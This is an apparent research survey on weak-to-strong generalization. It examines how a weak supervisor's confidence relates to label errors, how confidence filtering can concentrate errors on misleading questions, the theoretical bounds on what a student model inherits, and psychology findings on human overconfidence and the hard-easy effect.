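# Supervisor confidence as a signal of label error in small models and humans

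## Weak labels, confidence and how its quality is measured

Weak-to-strong generalization is an area of AI alignment research that studies what happens when a less capable supervisor labels the training data of a more capable model. Developers train chat assistants partly on human judgements of their answers, which works well as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. On tasks beyond the judges' competence, some of the labels will be wrong, and nobody will have an answer key to check them against. Researchers study this situation by using a small language model in place of the human judge.

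When there are no true labels to check against, the labeller's own confidence is the easiest clue to get about which labels are wrong. A confidence filter keeps the labels whose confidence passes a threshold and discards the rest. How well this works depends on how the labeller's confidence relates to its errors, and this relationship may differ between a small model and a person.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

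*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the standard form of the experiment. The researchers split a dataset in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels of the first half. The supervisor then labels the second half, and its predictions, some of them wrong, are the weak labels. The researchers train a larger model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. They also fine-tune a copy of the large model on true labels to get a ceiling, which is roughly how well the large model can do the task when its training data has no errors.

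The score of the experiment is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling model 80%, and the student 72%. The student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would score 0. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, it usually recovered only about a tenth.

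Some later papers report a "recovery" figure that looks like PGR but starts from a different baseline. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures from the untrained student's score instead of the weak supervisor's. In one comparison, the supervisor scores 43.1%, the untrained student 65.1%, the student trained on randomly chosen weak labels 69.3%, and a student trained on true labels 73.8%. The paper's formula gives a recovery of 48%, while the PGR formula gives 85% for the same scores.

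Part of the unrecovered gap comes from students learning their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that naively trained students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which can only happen if the students reproduce some of its errors. An obvious remedy is to remove the wrong labels before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues treat weak-to-strong training as mainly a problem of data selection, in which the hard part is knowing which weak labels to trust. Burns and colleagues had already tried filtering labels by confidence, but it helped only when the weak labels were very poor.

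All of this uses the small model as a stand-in for a person, but the original paper cautions that the errors of today's weak models "may be different from the types of errors humans will make" when they supervise superhuman systems. It proposes follow-up work to check whether results look similar when, for example, third-grade pupils supervise the strong model. A confidence filter relies on the labeller's confidence as well as its labels, and small models and humans also produce confidence in different ways.

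### Kinds of confidence

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and these probabilities can be used to measure its confidence in a classification. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) calculate a normalised confidence by dividing the probability of the chosen answer by the total probability of all permitted answers. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "no" 0.10 and words that are not permitted answers 0.60, its normalised confidence in "yes" is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. On every model and classification task they tried, normalised confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the raw probability did. For open-ended answers, they then ask the model whether the answer it has just given is correct, and measure the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

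Stated confidence is what a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It is the easiest kind of confidence to obtain, but it can be coarse and sensitive to how the question is asked. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which more than three quarters of the ratings on a 0–100 scale landed on three values. A filter cannot use such ratings to rank examples that share the same value. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering for points and passing. The ratings would have correlated strongly if the three formats had measured the same quantity, but the highest correlation was 0.25 and one was slightly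 negative.

Answer consistency can be measured without self-report. The experimenter asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its sampling, and calculates the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven out of ten answers match, consistency is 0.7. Consistency seems to carry partly different information from stated confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) drew two samples per mathematics question and found that a simple average of consistency and stated confidence separated right from wrong answers far better than either did alone.

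People rate their confidence on a scale ("guessing" to "certain", or 1 to 5) or as a percentage. On a question with two options, the percentage scale usually runs from 50 to 100, since anyone below 50 should have picked the other option. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, compare the human and machine measures. Stated confidence and consistency exist for both. On consistency, they cite the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory that a person's feeling of certainty arises from how well the candidate answers that come to mind agree with each other. Models also have output probabilities, but people can't report an equivalent. Steyvers and Peters note that, in models, confidence derived from output probabilities tends to pick out errors better than stated confidence does. Applying a filter tested on a small model's output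 probabilities to people's ratings therefore changes both the labeller and the kind of confidence, and the change in the kind of confidence alone may make the filter worse.

### Calibration and discrimination

A labeller is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that labels held at 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the labels into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by the number of labels in it:

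$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Zero is perfect. A labeller whose average confidence exceeds its accuracy is overconfident.

Discrimination concerns only order, meaning whether right labels get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means that every right label has higher confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 means that confidence carries no signal, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong labels tend to have higher confidence.

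A filter's coverage is the share of labels in a batch that it keeps, and its purity is the share of the kept labels that are correct.

Take ten labels, six right and four wrong, in order of the labeller's confidence:

| Item | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right |
| 2 | 0.95 | right |
| 3 | 0.91 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.88 | right |
| 5 | 0.84 | right |
| 6 | 0.77 | right |
| 7 | 0.71 | wrong |
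| 8 | 0.66 | right |
| 9 | 0.60 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.54 | wrong |

Six right and four wrong labels make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong label. Item 3, a confident error, has two right labels ranked above it. Item 7 has five, and items 9 and 10 each have all six. The right label therefore has the higher confidence in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. A filter that keeps the top half (50% coverage) keeps four right labels and one wrong one, so purity rises from 60% to 80%. The labeller is also overconfident, with an average confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 60%. This doesn't affect the filter, because it uses only the order of the confidence scores.

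If all ten labels instead have a confidence of 0.60, ECE is zero because accuracy is also 60%. But these confidences are useless for filtering, since every pair is tied, AUROC is 0.5, and any five labels the filter keeps will be 60% right on average. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gives the same example with a model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason.

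Real models come close to this case. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among sampled answers, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.070. But agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how much accuracy changes as confidence changes. The models answered only 28% of these questions correctly, and their stated confidence, once calibrated, mostly stayed near that base rate. Its ECE was low for much the same reason that a weather forecaster who always quotes the yearly average would have a low ECE.

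The opposite failure, poor calibration with good ranking, does much less harm. Suppose the six correct labels have confidences between 0.95 and 0.99 and the four wrong ones between 0.90 and 0.93. The labeller is grossly overconfident, with an average confidence of about 95% and an accuracy of 60%, yet AUROC is 1 and the most confident half of the labels are all correct. Xie and colleagues found a milder version in Qwen3 4B, which had an ECE of 0.196 and an AUROC of 0.80 on a test of common-sense questions. On the same test, GLM4 9B had an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its ECE was about eight times lower, but a filter that keeps a fixed share of the labels would work almost equally well with either model.

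Calibration does matter for choosing the threshold. Someone who trusts the overconfident labeller's numbers and keeps everything at 0.90 or above will keep all ten labels, including the errors. A small set of items with true labels can fix this by showing what accuracy a given confidence corresponds to, but it can't fix a confidence ranking that places errors above correct labels. Grimbly tested models on exam questions in 16 African languages and found that a model answering in order of confidence, highest first, could answer 7.6% of them without exceeding its error rate in English. Rescaling the confidences against true answers lowered ECE but did not change this share.

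Calibration matters less than discrimination when confidence is used to filter labels, but it also affects students that train on all the labels. In the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, the weak labels were "soft", meaning that the student trained on the supervisor's probability for each class and not just its predicted class, so badly scaled probabilities directly affect training. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive bounds on the student's error and calibration, and conclude that the weak model should be well calibrated as well as accurate.

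AUROC can miss differences that matter to a strict filter, because it averages over the whole ranking while the filter uses only the top. If the four errors in the table were in places 2, 8, 9 and 10, the number of correctly ordered pairs would still be 19 and AUROC would still be 0.79. But the top two labels would be 50% pure instead of 100%. A lenient filter that keeps seven labels would do better with the new order, with 86% purity instead of 71%. One confident error near the top hurts a strict filter a lot. Burns and colleagues tried a strict filter, which kept the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class.

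Purity also depends on how many labels were correct before filtering. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether its label is correct. On two sets of mathematics problems, with different weak models, the network's scores had nearly the same AUROC, 0.83 and 0.84. Purity after filtering was 69% on one set and 95% on the other, most likely because the first set is much harder and so had fewer correct labels before filtering.

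A labeller's AUROC also depends on the questions. Grimbly's models had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The difference nearly vanished when he kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages, because the models' confidence ranked answers poorly on those English questions too. Comparisons between people and models have the same problem if the two answer different questions, or answer the same questions with very different accuracy.

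Psychologists have a measure meant to correct for this, called meta-d′. As Liu and colleagues explain, it expresses how well confidence separates right from wrong answers in the same units as d′, which measures the person's ability at the task itself. When the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, confidence reflects all the information that went into the answer. The ratio is the better measure of self-knowledge, but it is less useful for judging a filter, because a filter works better when the labeller's errors are easy to spot, whether or not self-knowledge is the reason.

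### Hard items and deceptive items

Labellers go wrong on two sorts of question, and the difference matters more for filtering than the overall error rate does.

A hard item is one on which the labeller has little to go on. Most people asked which of two unfamiliar towns has more inhabitants are close to guessing, so about half their answers are right and the errors don't favour either town. A deceptive item is one that most people answer wrongly because a wrong answer looks right. For example, Rome is further north than New York, but New York has colder winters, so a person who reasons from the weather will choose New York, perhaps with some confidence. Accuracy on a deceptive two-option question therefore falls below the 50% expected from guessing.

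Hard questions can make a labeller overconfident. If its accuracy on them falls to 55% but its confidence falls only to 75%, the gap is 20 points. Its confidence will probably also rank answers less well among those questions, since right and wrong near-guesses feel much alike. But as long as confidence is lower on the hard questions than on the easy ones, it still ranks the easy ones higher across the whole batch. Raising the threshold then removes a larger proportion of the wrong labels than of the right ones, so purity rises, even though just over half of the hard labels removed were right. Either a higher threshold or rescaled confidence scores can compensate for the overconfidence.

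Deceptive items can reverse the order, because the cue that produces the wrong answer also produces the confidence in it. The people it misleads may be surer than the few who resist it. The laboratory evidence for this comes later. Suppose we add two deceptive items to the table above, both labelled wrongly, with confidences of 0.97 and 0.93. The batch now has twelve labels, half of them right. The top six by confidence contain three right and three wrong, a purity of 50%, so the filter gains nothing over keeping everything. The top five are only 40% pure, which is worse than no filter. AUROC over the whole batch is still 0.61, which would pass for a weak but usable signal.

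Raising the threshold makes this worse, and rescaling the confidence scores cannot help if it preserves their order, because the confident errors stay at the top. Removing them requires knowing which items are deceptive, and the labeller's confidence does not contain that information. Deceptive items are also defined in terms of people. A small model may get quite different questions wrong, so a batch of its labels could contain many hard items but hardly any that mislead it in the way Rome and New York mislead a person.

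## Theory: when filtering by confidence removes errors and when it concentrates them

Three numbers determine what a confidence filter does to purity. Let $a$ be the share of labels that are right before filtering, $h$ the share of the right labels that the filter keeps, and $f$ the share of the wrong labels that it keeps. The right labels that remain make up $ah$ of the original batch and the wrong ones $(1-a)f$, so

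$$\text{purity} = \frac{ah}{ah + (1-a)f}$$

The denominator is the coverage. Dividing the right labels by the wrong ones gives a form that is easier to read:

$$\frac{\text{purity}}{1-\text{purity}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{h}{f}$$

The filter multiplies the odds that a label is right by $h/f$, so it helps only if $h$ exceeds $f$. For the top five labels in the ten-label table above, $h$ is 0.67 and $f$ is 0.25, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 4. Adding the two deceptive items makes $h$ and $f$ equal for the top six, so keeping only those six does not improve the odds.

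The same ratio raises purity less when the labels are already good. With $h/f$ = 3, purity goes from 60% to 82%, but only from 90% to 96%.

### Fixed fraction and fixed threshold

A filter can keep a fixed fraction of the labels, such as the most confident quarter, or every label with confidence above a fixed threshold, such as 90%. Overconfidence affects these two rules differently.

Suppose a calibrated labeller produces 400 labels, 100 each at confidences of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. An overconfident labeller produces the same labels but reports confidences of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% instead. The overconfidence raises every rating without changing the order.

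| Rule | Calibrated labeller | Overconfident labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top quarter | 100 labels, 90% right | 100 labels, 90% right |
| Keep everything at 90% or above | 100 labels, 90% right | 300 labels, 80% right |

Filtering by a fixed fraction is unaffected because $h$ and $f$ depend only on the order of the labels by confidence. Filtering by a fixed threshold keeps 200 labels whose real accuracy is 70% or 80%.

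This immunity disappears when one ranking combines labels from people who differ in how overconfident they are. If the two labellers above each label 400 items and the filter keeps the most confident quarter of the combined 800, all 200 kept labels come from the overconfident labeller, and 85% of them are right. If the filter instead kept the most confident quarter of each person's labels, 90% would be right.

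A filter that keeps a fixed fraction of labels will do so even when most labels in the batch are wrong, so someone also has to choose a suitable fraction. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, studied training sets labelled by simple hand-written rules. They chose the fraction by testing the trained model on examples with true labels. With 100 such examples, they kept most of the benefit they got from validation sets that averaged more than 2,500 examples.

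### Ordinary and deceptive items in one batch

Neither rule helps if the confidence ranking is wrong for some items. In a hypothetical batch of 2,000 labels, 90% are for ordinary items. The labeller is right on 75% of these, and the filter keeps 60% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones. The other 10% are for deceptive items. The labeller is right on only 25% of these, and the filter keeps 40% of the right labels and 70% of the wrong ones.

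| Items | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, kept | Wrong, kept | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,350 | 450 | 810 | 90 | 75% → 90% |
| Deceptive | 50 | 150 | 20 | 105 | 25% → 16% |
| All | 1,400 | 600 | 830 | 195 | 70% → 81% |

The filter works well by the usual measure, since it keeps about half the labels and raises purity by 11 points. But deceptive items' share of the errors rises from 25% (150 of 600) to 54% (105 of 195). Filtering reduces the number of deceptive errors, but it shrinks the training set by a larger proportion, so their share of the set rises from 7.5% to 10%.

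A stricter filter would concentrate the remaining errors further in deceptive items. Suppose it keeps 30% of the correct labels and 4% of the wrong ones on ordinary items, and 16% of the correct labels and 46% of the wrong ones on deceptive items. Coverage falls to 25% and purity barely changes, at 83%, but deceptive items now account for 79% of the errors.

This doesn't show in the overall figure because ordinary items dominate the average. At the retention rates in the table, the filter would raise overall purity until about 45% of the batch was deceptive. Someone who checked a random sample of kept labels against true answers would see the improvement and have no reason to look further. To notice the problem, they would have to calculate purity separately for deceptive items, which requires knowing which items are deceptive.

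There is a theoretical reason to expect $f$ to exceed $h$ on deceptive items. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, analysed classifiers that answer only when confident. Each answer has a margin, equal to its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A filter with threshold $\tau$ removes the answers whose margins lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric, bell-shaped margin distributions, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy if it was at least 50% before filtering and steadily worsens it otherwise.

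A normal distribution of margins with a standard deviation of 1 shows why. If the mean is 0.5, 69% of the answers are right, and keeping only those with margins above 1 or below −1 raises that to 82%, because many more answers lie above 1 than below −1. If the mean is −0.5, the same filter lowers the share of right answers from 31% to 18%. Most labels on a two-option deceptive item are wrong by definition, so if their margins are normally distributed, filtering makes the remaining labels less accurate. Laboratory measurements are needed to determine whether people's confidence follows this pattern.

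Neural networks can show the same reversal when a shortcut they learned in training misleads them. Jones and colleagues tested five datasets in which some feature, such as the background of a photograph, usually but not always goes with the right answer. Average accuracy rose on all five as the confidence threshold rose. But on a hair-colour recognition task, where the misleading feature was gender, accuracy fell for the worst-served group. The paper calls this an "insidious failure mode" because average accuracy improves while it happens. Three other datasets gave mixed results. On two of these, accuracy in the worst-served group started above 50%, but the margins had a long tail of confident errors. Starting above 50% therefore doesn't guarantee that filtering will help if the margins are not symmetric.

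The errors left by the filter are also more systematic, because a larger share of them follow a misleading cue that a student can learn. An idealised student with unlimited data learns the most common label for each kind of input. As long as right labels outnumber wrong ones on every kind of ordinary input, it learns to answer all ordinary items correctly. It learns the wrong answer on deceptive items, because most of their labels are wrong both before and after filtering. Its accuracy is therefore 90% with or without the filter, and the 11-point rise in purity brings no benefit except perhaps faster learning. The filter also reduces the number of correct labels on deceptive items, which are the evidence against the misleading cue, from 50 to 20. Real students have limited data and learn less neatly, and training experiments with differently structured errors test how far this reasoning applies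 to them.

### The cost of discarding hard examples

A filter that works as intended on ordinary items still changes the mix of easy and hard items the student trains on. Suppose the 1,800 ordinary items above consist of 900 easy ones, labelled with 95% accuracy, and 900 hard ones, labelled with 55% accuracy. The figures in the table are consistent with a filter that keeps 80% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones. Hard items then shrink from half of the ordinary training data to a fifth. The filter removes 351 wrong labels on hard items but also 369 correct ones, leaving the student with 126 of the original 495 correctly labelled hard items.

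Researchers in semi-supervised learning, where a model trains partly on its own labels, encountered this trade-off earlier. *FixMatch* (2020) tracks both the share of labels above its confidence threshold that are wrong, which it calls "impurity", and the number of labels that fall below the threshold. *SoftMatch* (2023) describes the same trade-off between the quality and quantity of labels.

Lang and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. They bound how much worse a classifier trained on weak labels can be than the best classifier of its kind. If there are two classes with equal error rates and the filter leaves their proportions alone, the bound is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

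$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)\sqrt{k}}$$

where $p$ is purity and $k$ is coverage. A filter tightens the bound if it increases $(2p-1)\sqrt{k}$. For the hypothetical batch, this quantity is 0.40 with no filter and 0.44 with the filter in the table, a slight improvement. With the stricter filter it is 0.33, so the extra purity no longer pays for the lost labels.

The formula also implies that even a perfect filter that keeps 20% of the labels beats no filter only if fewer than about 72% of the labels were correct before filtering. If the filter keeps 5%, that threshold falls to 61%. This may partly explain why such strict filters helped only with very poor labels in the original weak-to-strong experiments.

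The proof makes the strong assumption that, given the true label, the information the supervisor used is independent of the information the student uses. The motivating case is a labeller that reads a radiologist's notes and a student that sees only the X-ray. Under this assumption, errors within a class cannot cluster in any kind of item that the student can recognise. Deceptive items violate the assumption whenever the student can see the misleading cue, which is likely when both read the same question. The calculation above therefore accounts for the harm from losing data but not the harm from concentrated errors.

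### What the student inherits from its supervisor

Yao and colleagues, whose recommendation of a well-calibrated supervisor came up earlier, derive their bounds from the disagreement between the two models. Let $E_w$ and $E_s$ be the errors of the weak supervisor and the student, $M_w$ and $M_s$ their calibration errors, and $D$ the disagreement between them. Errors and disagreement are averages of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Then, for some constant $C$,

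$$E_w - C\sqrt{D} \;\le\; E_s \;\le\; E_w + C\sqrt{D}$$

$$M_w - 2\sqrt{1-e^{-D}} \;\le\; M_s \;\le\; M_w + 2\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$$

A student that imitates its supervisor closely has a small $D$, so its accuracy and calibration are roughly the same as the supervisor's. To do much better, it has to disagree with the labels it trains on. With two classes, $M$ is twice the expected calibration error (ECE), so a disagreement of 0.01 keeps the student's ECE within 0.10 of the supervisor's. A disagreement of 0.1 widens that margin to 0.31, which rules out very little.

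In their tests, small language models learned from a weaker model's labels to pick the more harmless of two chatbot answers. With longer training, the students' accuracy and calibration moved towards the supervisor's. GPT-2-XL eventually did worse than the much smaller GPT-2-Base that had supervised it. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a related pattern in a mathematical model of image classifiers. When data is plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues.

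The bounds require little more than that outputs be positive probabilities, so they hold even when errors are clustered. But they are averages over all items, so they cannot distinguish clustered errors from scattered ones. Calibration cannot distinguish them either. Suppose a supervisor labels 90 ordinary items and 10 deceptive ones, all at 80% confidence, and is right on 78 of the ordinary items and 2 of the deceptive ones. It is right on 80 of the 100, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. A student that copies it will be equally well calibrated and wrong on eight of the ten deceptive items. With filtering, the student trains on only the kept items, and close agreement with the supervisor on those doesn't guarantee close agreement on the discarded ones.

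### When a student corrects wrong labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) looks at the structure of the errors directly. Its explanation uses neighbours, which are very similar items, such as paraphrases of the same text. Suppose a wrongly labelled review has many correctly labelled paraphrases. A student that gives similar texts the same answer can't match both the wrong label and the right ones. If it fits the labels well overall, it will tend to match the right ones.

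The theorem requires two things. The student must be robust, giving most items the same label as their neighbours. The data must also satisfy a condition called expansion: any large enough group of correctly labelled items, of the sort the student could get right, must have neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. Expansion of $c$ means that a group containing a share $s$ of the correctly labelled items has neighbours that make up more than $cs$ of the wrongly labelled items. For a fully robust student, the bound within a class is

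$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with weak labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of weak labels in that class that are wrong. Without expansion, the last term would be just $\alpha$. Once $c$ exceeds two thirds, the term becomes negative, and the student's true error must be lower than its disagreement with the weak labels.

One test of the bound used film reviews and a crude supervisor that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible" and abstained when the counts were equal. In one class, expansion was 0.85, and the supervisor was wrong on 11% of the reviews it labelled and the student on 4%. In the other class, expansion was 0.50, and the supervisor was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%. The bound had indicated correction in the first class but not in the second. The test covered one dataset and a simple student, and the heuristic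 used to estimate expansion may miss the worst case.

Deceptive items fit these assumptions badly. On their own, they fall outside the theorem, which requires fewer than half of the labels to be wrong. They can be included in a larger class, but then the correctly labelled ordinary items need neighbours among the deceptive errors, and a paraphrase of a misleading question is usually just as misleading. If ordinary and deceptive items in the hypothetical batch are never neighbours, and both classes have the same mixture, the correctly labelled ordinary items can reach at most the 450 ordinary errors out of 600, which limits $c$ to 0.78. After filtering, they can reach only 90 of 195 errors, and the limit drops to 0.47, because the filter has removed mainly ordinary errors, which the student had a chance of correcting by itself.

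The same theory is more encouraging about hard items that a filter discards. Filtering in effect makes the supervisor abstain on those items, and Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan also bound the student's error on items with no label. A robust student can still learn to answer them if they have both rightly and wrongly labelled neighbours in suitable proportions. On the film reviews where the word-counting supervisor abstained, the student's error was 16% in one class and 29% in the other, far better than guessing. Discarding hard examples therefore does less harm when they resemble easy ones that the filter keeps.

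Removing items of a kind that the supervisor labels poorly can even improve the student on that kind. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a supervisor that has seen few examples of a minority group, such as birds photographed against an unusual background. In the paper's linear model, a student trained on enough of the supervisor's labels beats the supervisor when the minority share is the same in both models' training data. When the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can vanish even with unlimited labels. A confidence filter can raise or lower the student's share.

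In image experiments where the supervisor had seen few or no minority examples and the student's data was balanced, they retrained the student on the items it was most confident about. This dropped proportionally more minority items, yet compared with retraining on everything, it raised overall accuracy by 3 to 5 points and accuracy on the worst-served group by 4 to 9 points. This setting favours the filter because the filter used the student's confidence rather than the supervisor's and kept fewer of the troublesome items. A filter based on a misled labeller's confidence keeps more of them. Their theory also assumes that the supervisor's errors come from noisy and limited data, not from a misleading cue.

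Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the most general account of which supervisor errors the student inherits, though only for students that learn linearly under squared error. They split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent and a part it cannot. In the simplest case, the student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. Two sets of supervisors with the same average squared error can therefore produce students with different errors. In their example, both sets average 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a compatible result for linear regression, where the student can filter out random variation in the supervisor's labels but its performance is limited by what the supervisor structurally lacks. A strong student can easily represent a simple misleading cue, so on this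 account it would inherit the deceptive errors.

Adding more supervisors doesn't solve the problem if they all make the same mistake. Li and Cai show that an error common to all supervisors can't be detected from unlabelled data, because the labels would look the same if the shared answer were true. They construct two situations that have identical weak labels but different best weightings of the supervisors, and no procedure can tell the two apart without some true labels. People misled by the same question pose the same problem, because their agreement looks like agreement based on knowledge.

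## Laboratory experiments on human overconfidence and difficulty

Psychologists have compared people's confidence with their accuracy since at least the 1950s. Their most repeated finding is the hard-easy effect, in which confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. As a result, people are overconfident on hard sets of questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

### The founding experiments

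Most of the evidence comes from one task. A person reads a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, picks one, and states the probability, from 50% to 100%, that the choice is right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews the early work, including a series of experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Across 16 experiments and sub-experiments, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence only from 65% to 86%. Accuracy and confidence were closely correlated (0.91), so people did notice that some tests were harder, but they didn't adjust their confidence enough.

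At first the researchers called a question hard if many participants got it wrong. This exaggerates the effect, because a question that people miss through bad luck counts as hard, and their confidence in their answers then looks excessive. As a check, they gave a hard test of 50 questions to 48 new people and an easy one to another 45, and found almost the same pattern. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) fixed the difficulty in advance. Each of their 500 questions compared two numbers, such as the populations of two cities, and a question counted as easy if the larger number was at least about 1.8 times the smaller. Participants got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones.

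The experiment measured how far confidence follows difficulty:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{confidence}_{\text{easy}} - \text{confidence}_{\text{hard}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{easy}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{hard}}}$$

A value of 1 is ideal, and 0 means that confidence ignores difficulty. The 12 participants with no training averaged 0.37, so a fall of 24 points in accuracy would lower their confidence by only about 9. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that this group would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got about 78% right. Together, the two figures give a rough idea of what to expect on other tests:

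| Accuracy | Expected average confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 11 points too high |
| 78% | 78% | none |
| 90% | 82% | 8 points too low |

Professionals can be even less sensitive to difficulty. Researchers gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians saw each case in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive tests, and gave diagnoses and confidence ratings from 0 to 10 along the way. They correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence only fell from 7.2 to 6.4. If 10 on this scale means 100%, sensitivity was about 0.16. Two cases at each level are too few to give a reliable figure for medicine in general, and physicians may not have read the scale as a probability. Still, if their diagnoses had been used as labels, about 94% of the labels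 for the harder cases would have been wrong, with only slightly lower confidence. The more confident physicians also requested fewer additional tests, so they were less likely to discover their errors.

### How much of the effect is an artefact

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that overconfidence and the hard-easy effect depend on how experimenters choose their questions. People who don't know which of two cities is larger rely on cues, such as whether they have heard of the city, and their confidence roughly matches how often a cue works in everyday life. But quiz writers like surprising facts, so a quiz contains too many questions on which the usual cue fails. If this is right, overconfidence should disappear when the experimenter draws questions at random from a natural set, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants.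 Their participants weren't overconfident on city questions drawn this way, of which they got 72% right, but were overconfident on ordinary general-knowledge questions, of which they got 53% right.

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied that the city questions were also easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference. They found that people were overconfident on questions about American states, answering 68% correctly for population and about 50% for voting rates and education.

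Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compared 95 earlier data sets in which experimenters had picked the questions with 35 in which they had drawn them at random. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. Difficulty explained only part of this difference. Among data sets matched at an average accuracy of 65%, overconfidence was 10 points on picked questions and 5 points on random ones.

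They also identified statistical reasons to expect a hard-easy effect even from people with no bias:

- **Scale limits.** A person who feels 100% sure can only err downwards when reporting it, and a person who is guessing can only err upwards from 50%. Random error in the ratings therefore pulls average confidence towards the middle of the scale, which makes people look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.
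- **Counting accuracy twice.** Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. If people score badly on a set of questions by chance, the same bad luck makes the set look hard and makes them look overconfident.
- **Regression to the mean.** Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated, so sets of questions with unusually low accuracy tend to have confidence that is less unusually low.

Juslin and his co-authors corrected for the first two in 17 data sets from their own laboratory, all with random questions. Before correction, overconfidence rose by 0.63 points for each one-point fall in accuracy. That is a sensitivity of 0.37, the same as in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained group. After both corrections, overconfidence rose by 0.20 points for each one-point fall, a sensitivity of 0.80, and the 95% confidence interval for this slope included zero.

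In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) derived the conditions for the hard-easy effect mathematically and concluded that nearly every kind of judge will show it. Overconfidence shrinks as accuracy rises whenever an extra point of accuracy brings less than an extra point of confidence, and many things can cause that. The effect is therefore poor evidence for any particular bias in how people think.

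Some of the effect is probably real despite these objections. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff fixed difficulty in advance, each person answered 250 questions at each level, so luck could have had little influence on the scores. Juslin and colleagues estimated that scale limits alone would produce a slope of about 0.22, or a sensitivity of 0.78, and the untrained participants' sensitivity was far lower. Trick questions are not an obvious explanation either, because the people who compiled the 500 questions were told to avoid them. But the questions were not a random sample, and the rating errors may have been larger than in the Swedish data.

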